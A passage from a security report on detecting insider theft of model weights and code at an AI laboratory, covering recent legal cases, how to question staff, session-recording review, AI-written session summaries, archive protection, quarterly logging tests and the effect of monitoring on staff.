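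Press and court accounts describe the files as source code. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports an accusation that Li took the "entire code base". Daily Journal's *xAI’s lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports that the judge in a related case wrote that Li had moved xAI's source code to personal devices. xAI lists model weights among its trade secrets, but these accounts don't include them in what he is accused of taking.

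In September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts temporarily for examination. Its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. The order let him object to some of these demands under his right against self-incrimination, since he faced a criminal investigation.

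xAI sued OpenAI separately. According to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, xAI alleged that Li had opened the personal accounts holding its code from OpenAI's network, and that OpenAI knew about this and did nothing. The judge dismissed the suit for a second time in June 2026, without permission to amend it again, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. That ruling didn't decide xAI's claims against Li himself.

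In both cases, the most useful evidence in the logs was that the data went to a personal destination. Neither employee had to move terabytes, so a limit designed to slow the theft of weights would probably not have stopped them.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

No publicly known case involves an employee stealing a frontier model's weights. Ding took technical documents, the accusation against Li concerns source code, and the OpenAI engineer charged over a hidden recording device is accused of targeting a conference room.

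Weights have also leaked after developers gave them to people outside the company. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama models online soon after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In early 2024, Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models.

The lack of public cases could mean that thefts are rare, that companies keep them quiet or that nobody notices them. It also makes the assumption of one theft a year very uncertain. If this laboratory had one theft every ten years, only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 0.005 percent. Most of the people staff question will therefore be innocent, even if the detector is excellent.

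### Asking a researcher about a copy

Before contacting anyone, staff should spend a few minutes checking the ticket, the request and the emergency log, which may explain the copy. They should also save the relevant logs and search the person's earlier transfers. The search should come first because an investigator who knows about only one upload can't tell if the person leaves out hundreds more, as Google's experience with Ding shows. It should cover only transfers of company data, so that asking about one copy doesn't turn into inspecting someone's private life.

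The first message should describe the event and ask an open question. The security team might write to Ines: "We saw a 4-bit copy of the main model in your scratch directory on Monday, and it doesn't seem to have been used. What was it for, and are there any other copies?" This gives her the facts she needs to remember what happened. Asking "Why did you copy the model without permission?" presupposes that she lacked permission and would make most people defensive. The team should send the message within a day or two, before she forgets the details.

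If someone may have stolen a researcher's account, staff should call her on a known number instead of writing, because an intruder might read and answer a message. They should first ask whether she made the copy. If she didn't, staff can lock the account at once and treat her as a witness.

The researcher's explanation should lead to something staff can check. An abandoned experiment may have left a notebook, a message to a colleague or a disappointing test score. But people forget things, and a missing note doesn't show that she is lying. Staff shouldn't close a case just because someone has signed a statement that they deleted the files. Ding's statement was false, and xAI alleges that the certificate Li signed was too. If a copy reached a personal account, the laboratory needs legal advice on how to confirm that it is gone.

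An informal question is no longer enough if the data went somewhere the laboratory doesn't control, or if the person's answer clearly contradicts the logs. Staff should suspend the person's access to weights, preserve the evidence and bring in the legal and personnel teams. They should also tell the person that this is now a formal investigation, because continuing to present it as a friendly chat would be unfair and would make colleagues distrust later questions.

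The laboratory can make questions feel less like accusations by asking about ordinary copies too. Suppose it picks one copy at random each week and asks the same questions about it. With about eight real alarms a year, 52 of the 60 people it contacts would have been selected at random, and everyone would know this. The draw should include managers and senior researchers.

When the answer makes sense, staff should thank the person and tell them the matter is closed. They should also record the explanation, so that the next engineer who does the same work doesn't get the same question. If Ines used the scratch directory because the fixed one was too slow, the laboratory should make the fixed one faster.

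## Reviewing the recordings and testing that nothing is missed

The questions to Ines started from a log entry, and most reviews of session recordings should too, because there are too many recordings to watch. If each of the 400 people spends four hours a day in recorded sessions, the laboratory records 1,600 hours a day. Watching it all would take 200 reviewers working eight hours a day, or 100 at double speed.

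### Choosing what to watch

Reviewers should watch a session when an alert points to it, after any use of emergency access, and when a random draw selects it. A week might look like this:

| Reason for the review | Sessions | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts of all kinds | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Emergency access | 1 at most | 60 | 1 |
| Random draw from the 90 sessions with a grant to open weights | 9 | 20 | 3 |
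| Random draw from all other sessions | 12 | 10 | 2 |

Reviewing 8,000 hours of recordings this way takes 11 hours, about a quarter of one person's week. The draw covers a tenth of the sessions that can open weights, so someone with the average of 1.5 grants a week has about an 87 percent chance of having at least one reviewed in three months.

The draw would still miss a single theft nine times out of ten, but it is better at finding common problems. If 1 percent of ordinary sessions show a password on screen, the 156 that reviewers draw each quarter have a 79 percent chance of including at least one such session.

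The reviewer should search the logs before replaying anything. If the kernel log shows when a `cp` command ran, for example, the reviewer can watch five minutes of the replay instead of four hours. The kernel log is also better for finding commands. A recording contains every typing correction, and full-screen programs redraw text in pieces, so a search of the recorded text can miss a command that was visible on screen. The recorded text is more useful for finding output, such as an error message.

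A serious investigation needs the original file as well as the replay. HashiCorp warns that Boundary's replays leave out some settings that a user's computer sends when it opens a session, and that these can change which program a command runs. The kernel log shows which program ran because it records each program's full path.

### Summaries written by AI

Teleport can use a language model to summarize each terminal session after it ends. The feature is off by default, and "its accuracy may vary", according to Teleport's *Session Recording Summaries*. Each summary comes with a risk level that can trigger an alert. Reviewers can search the summaries in plain language or by access request, which would let them find every session in which Ruth used a particular grant.

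Long sessions may get no summary. Teleport's default limit is 200 kB, which a session would reach in about ten minutes at HashiCorp's estimate of 20 KB per minute. Teleport stores recordings differently, so this is only a rough guide. An administrator can raise the limit, but the session must still fit in the model's context window. At the same rate, four hours of terminal work would come to 4.8 MB, or between 1.2 and 2.4 million tokens at the two to four bytes per token that Teleport observed. The search covers only summarized sessions, and nobody can request a summary later. The laboratory should therefore list the sessions without summaries and draw more of its random sample from them.

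Summarizing everything would also be expensive. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, a day's 1,600 hours would cost $2,400 to $4,800. Covering only the 360 hours a week in which people hold grants would cost about $540 to $1,080 a week. Teleport sends the text to OpenAI, Amazon or a model the customer runs. An AI laboratory has good reason to run its own model, since the recordings contain unreleased research.

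Teleport's claims for the feature are about speed. Arent (2025) wrote in *AI Session Recording Summaries for SSH, Kubernetes Exec, and Postgres* that Teleport's customers can easily accumulate more than 5,000 hours of recordings a month, too many for people to review proactively. Teleport (2025) said in its press release that customers had reported a 90 percent cut in review time. Even with that saving, this laboratory would need 20 full-time reviewers to cover everything. The figure doesn't measure how often a summary omits an important command.

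An independent 2025 study by Kramer and colleagues examined summaries of 50 real security incidents with the help of 18 analysts. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), the summaries that models wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and models worked together, the summaries took less effort and were more readable and consistent. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, attributes the weak results partly to a lack of structured reasoning and tools, which newer systems have.

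Microsoft's trial of its own security assistant was more favorable, with a 46.2 percent gain on a summarizing task among 149 novice analysts. But *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) points out that the trial dates from 2023, was unblinded and has not been independently replicated.

Models have improved since then. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them at the level expected of a junior analyst, on 25 simulated incidents and 135 alerts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both now more than a year old, did significantly better than earlier models, especially on complex incidents, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

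*SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on disk images from ten compromised cloud machines. The models reliably found the problems that alerts had exposed but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found and fixed every problem on any machine. These results are discouraging for a laboratory that hopes to use AI to catch what its other detectors miss.

None of these studies tested summaries of terminal recordings, so the laboratory has to measure how accurate the summaries are itself. Staff could copy a harmless test file during 60 otherwise ordinary sessions and check whether each summary mentions it. If all 60 do, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that summaries miss fewer than about 5 percent of copies like these. Until then, I would use summaries to decide which sessions to review first, but never to close an alert.

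Security analysts interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described using language models to draft reports and explain technical findings to executives. This is a less risky use because a reviewer who has just watched the session can correct the draft.

### Protecting the recordings

The archive contains unreleased research, private remarks and some passwords. Even if the recordings leave out typed input, they still capture a password that a program prints or that someone types at the wrong prompt. At 20 KB per minute, a year of everyone's terminal work takes up about 480 GB, which a thief could carry on one disk.

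The laboratory should turn on Teleport's encryption and keep the keys in a separate service, so that someone who copies the archive can't read it. In 2025 Teleport also added finer control over who can view which recordings. Arent gives the example of a team that can review only its own sessions. Such a restriction limits how far research secrets spread, but reviewers may be reluctant to report their friends, so someone from another team should handle the alerts.

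Encryption doesn't prevent recordings from being deleted. HashiCorp notes that anyone with access to the external storage can change or delete Boundary's recordings without going through Boundary, so the storage itself has to block changes and deletions. Amazon S3 can do this with a feature called Object Lock. In its strict mode, not even the customer's most powerful account can overwrite or delete a locked file before a set date.

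The same lock prevents the laboratory from deleting a private conversation recorded by accident. If each recording is encrypted with its own key, the laboratory can destroy that key to make the file unreadable. Doing so also destroys evidence, so it should require two people and leave an entry in a log that neither can edit.

Because storage is cheap, the retention period depends mainly on privacy and on how late an investigation might start. Google found Linwei Ding's first uploads more than 19 months after he made them. The laboratory could keep ordinary sessions for six months and sessions with a grant for two years, along with the access, kernel and transfer logs. A legal case would extend these periods for the recordings involved. Summaries and search indexes need the same deletion dates because they contain much of the same information.

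To view someone else's recording, a reviewer should enter a case number and get a second person's approval for that recording only. For the random draw, one approval can cover the week's list. People should be able to watch their own sessions without approval, which Teleport's standard user role allows. Teleport's auditor role gives access to everyone's recordings, so few people should hold it permanently.

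### Watching the security staff

A security engineer who can change the recorders, read the archive and delete files could steal research and remove the evidence, so the laboratory should give these powers to different people. The person who maintains the recorders doesn't need the keys to the archive, and reviewers don't need permission to change what the recorders capture.

Security staff should also be in the random draw, and someone from outside their team should review their recordings. The log server should send its own administrators' sessions to storage that another department controls.

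The log of who viewed which recording also needs to be checked. Someone in the legal department could do this monthly, using software to match each viewing to a case number. At about 32 reviews a week, there would be around 140 viewings a month, and the checker would need to ask only about those without a valid case. A decoy recording with a tempting title, such as an executive's name, would help reveal anyone browsing the recordings.

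### A test to repeat each quarter

The laboratory's daily checks each test only part of the logging. Every quarter, a tester should also copy a harmless marked file by every route engineers use. The file could hold 1 GB of random numbers in the same format as the weights, with a unique string at the start. It goes in its own directory under `/weights`.

Suppose Lena runs the test. Only she and the head of security know the date. She gets an ordinary access grant, copies the file by all six routes and notes the time of each copy. The security team then checks which records reached the log server, how long they took to arrive and whose name they contain.

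| Route | Records that should appear | Result | Slowest record | Name in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Session recording, program start, file opening, storage read | All 4 | Storage, 70 seconds | `lena` |
| Notebook | Code in the cell, file opening, storage read | All 3 | Storage, 65 seconds | `lena` |
| Managed editor | Terminal text, program start, file opening, storage read | 3 of 4, no terminal text | Storage, 72 seconds | `lena` |
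| Batch job | Access request, scheduler record, file opening, storage read, network traffic | All 5 | Network, 5 minutes | `run-4702`, which the access request links to `lena` |
| Transfer service | Transfer entry, storage read, storage write | All 3 | Storage write, 80 seconds | `lena` in the transfer entry, the service's account in the others |
| AI agent | Launch record, transcript, program start, file opening, storage read | All 5 | Transcript, 3 minutes | `agent-5388`, which the launch record links to `lena` |

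In this example, the editor's terminal text never arrived. An update 11 days earlier had reset the setting that starts each terminal under a recorder. The team moves the setting to a system file that updates can't overwrite, then repeats the test. It also adds an alert for any editor session that has commands in the kernel log but no terminal text.

The team should then find out what it lost. The kernel log lists 212 editor sessions that ran commands during those 11 days. Nobody can recreate the screen text from these sessions, so the team records the dates and cause of the gap in the archive. An investigator who later finds the gap will know that Ruth didn't delete anything.

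One copy per route may miss a fault that affects only some machines. If 10 percent of the compute nodes have a broken logger, a job on a single node will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Testing 29 random nodes would find it with about 95 percent probability, but running the short job on all 128 is simpler.

Lena should also make one copy that no request covers and note when someone contacts her. A response after 12 hours would come too late to stop the 4-bit model from leaving at 100 megabits per second. She should run this part on a weekend at least once a year. A week later, she can check whether the search for stray copies has found all the copies she left.

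### Measures worth tracking

| Measure | Example for one quarter | What a worse figure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a complete recording | 99.2% | A recorder is failing |
| Grants never used | 211 of 1,170, or 18% | People request access in case they need it |
| Typical time from first to last use of a grant | 50 minutes out of four hours | Grants last longer than the work |
| Test records that appeared | 23 of 24 | An update has broken a recorder |
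| Time until someone asked about the unapproved test copy | 40 minutes | Nobody is reading the alerts |
| Recordings viewed without a case number | 0 | Someone is browsing |

The total number of sessions has to come from a source other than the recorder, such as the gateway's list of connections. Otherwise, a recorder that missed half the sessions would still appear to have recorded 100 percent of them.

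Unused access grants are worth asking about because they add security risk without helping anyone. Many may have a simple cause, such as engineers requesting access in the morning because approvals are slow in the afternoon. The laboratory shouldn't set a target for the number of alerts closed, since the easiest way for reviewers to meet it is to dismiss alerts unread.

### The recording device at OpenAI

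Logs of ordinary office tools can help an investigation, as in the case of the OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 over a hidden recording device. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. They concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted.

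The engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, joined the company in July 2025. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarizes the complaint. The room had no camera when the device was installed, but other cameras in the office showed him near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The company then added a camera to the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. He is also accused of leaving a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder elsewhere in the building.

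The complaint alleges that Alfozan used an internal productivity tool to ask about building addresses and meeting rooms, including the rooms' capacities and calendars. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he also used an AI tool for employees to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports an allegation that someone used an account associated with his spouse to ask a chatbot about continuous recording, live listening and encryption. Some of the prompts included the device's MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of network hardware.

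In these accounts, the investigation began with the device, not the logs. A new employee might ask where a meeting room is, so an alert for such questions would mostly flag innocent people. The questions became useful once investigators knew which room mattered. The MAC address is much stronger evidence because few people would have a reason to type it. But the account's name doesn't prove who typed it. Investigators face the same problem when an agent works under Ruth's account.

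OpenAI said in its own statement that it had used its AI models to understand the device and identify the employee who planted it, but did not specify which records the models had searched. It fired him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He isn't charged with espionage, and his trial is set for January 20, 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). On November 24, a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. He would pay half, and three friends would guarantee the rest (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). The judge cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government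 (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

Prosecutors and the defense still disagree about how much the investigation has found. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, quotes a defense motion saying prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theory that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, and called him a flight risk.

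Constantin also reports that the trial judge was worried that the defense wasn't getting all the evidence it should. A laboratory that reports an employee to the police should expect defense lawyers to examine its logs, so it should save all its searches, including those that found nothing.

### How monitoring affects staff

Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2023) and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring increased stress regardless of how employers did it, though workers had more positive attitudes where it was more open and less invasive.

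The evidence on whether monitoring reduces misconduct is mixed. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 392 restaurants that adopted software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behavior. But in *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Chase Thiel and colleagues found that monitoring can make people more likely to break rules by making them feel less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

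None of this research involved engineers with access to model weights. But the restaurant software looked for a specific kind of theft, which makes it more like an alert about unapproved copies than a manager watching someone's screen. So I expect narrow, well-explained monitoring to do less harm than a general right to look at anyone's work.

The laboratory should publish what it records, how long it keeps the recordings, who can view them and for what reasons. It should rule out using them to judge performance or to find out who raised a safety concern, because researchers who suspect either use will discuss problems somewhere else. After a review, staff should tell the person recorded that someone watched their session and why, unless an investigation is still open.

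Publishing the rules gives a dishonest employee some information, but the most important controls don't depend on secrecy. The firewall blocks an unlisted destination whether or not Paul knows it does. The laboratory can keep the exact alert thresholds and the locations of its decoys private and publish everything else.

The laboratory can check whether recording is damaging trust by running a short anonymous survey before recording starts and repeating it every six months. It can also count how many misplaced copies people report themselves. If these reports fall while the search for misplaced copies finds as many as before, people have probably become afraid to admit mistakes.
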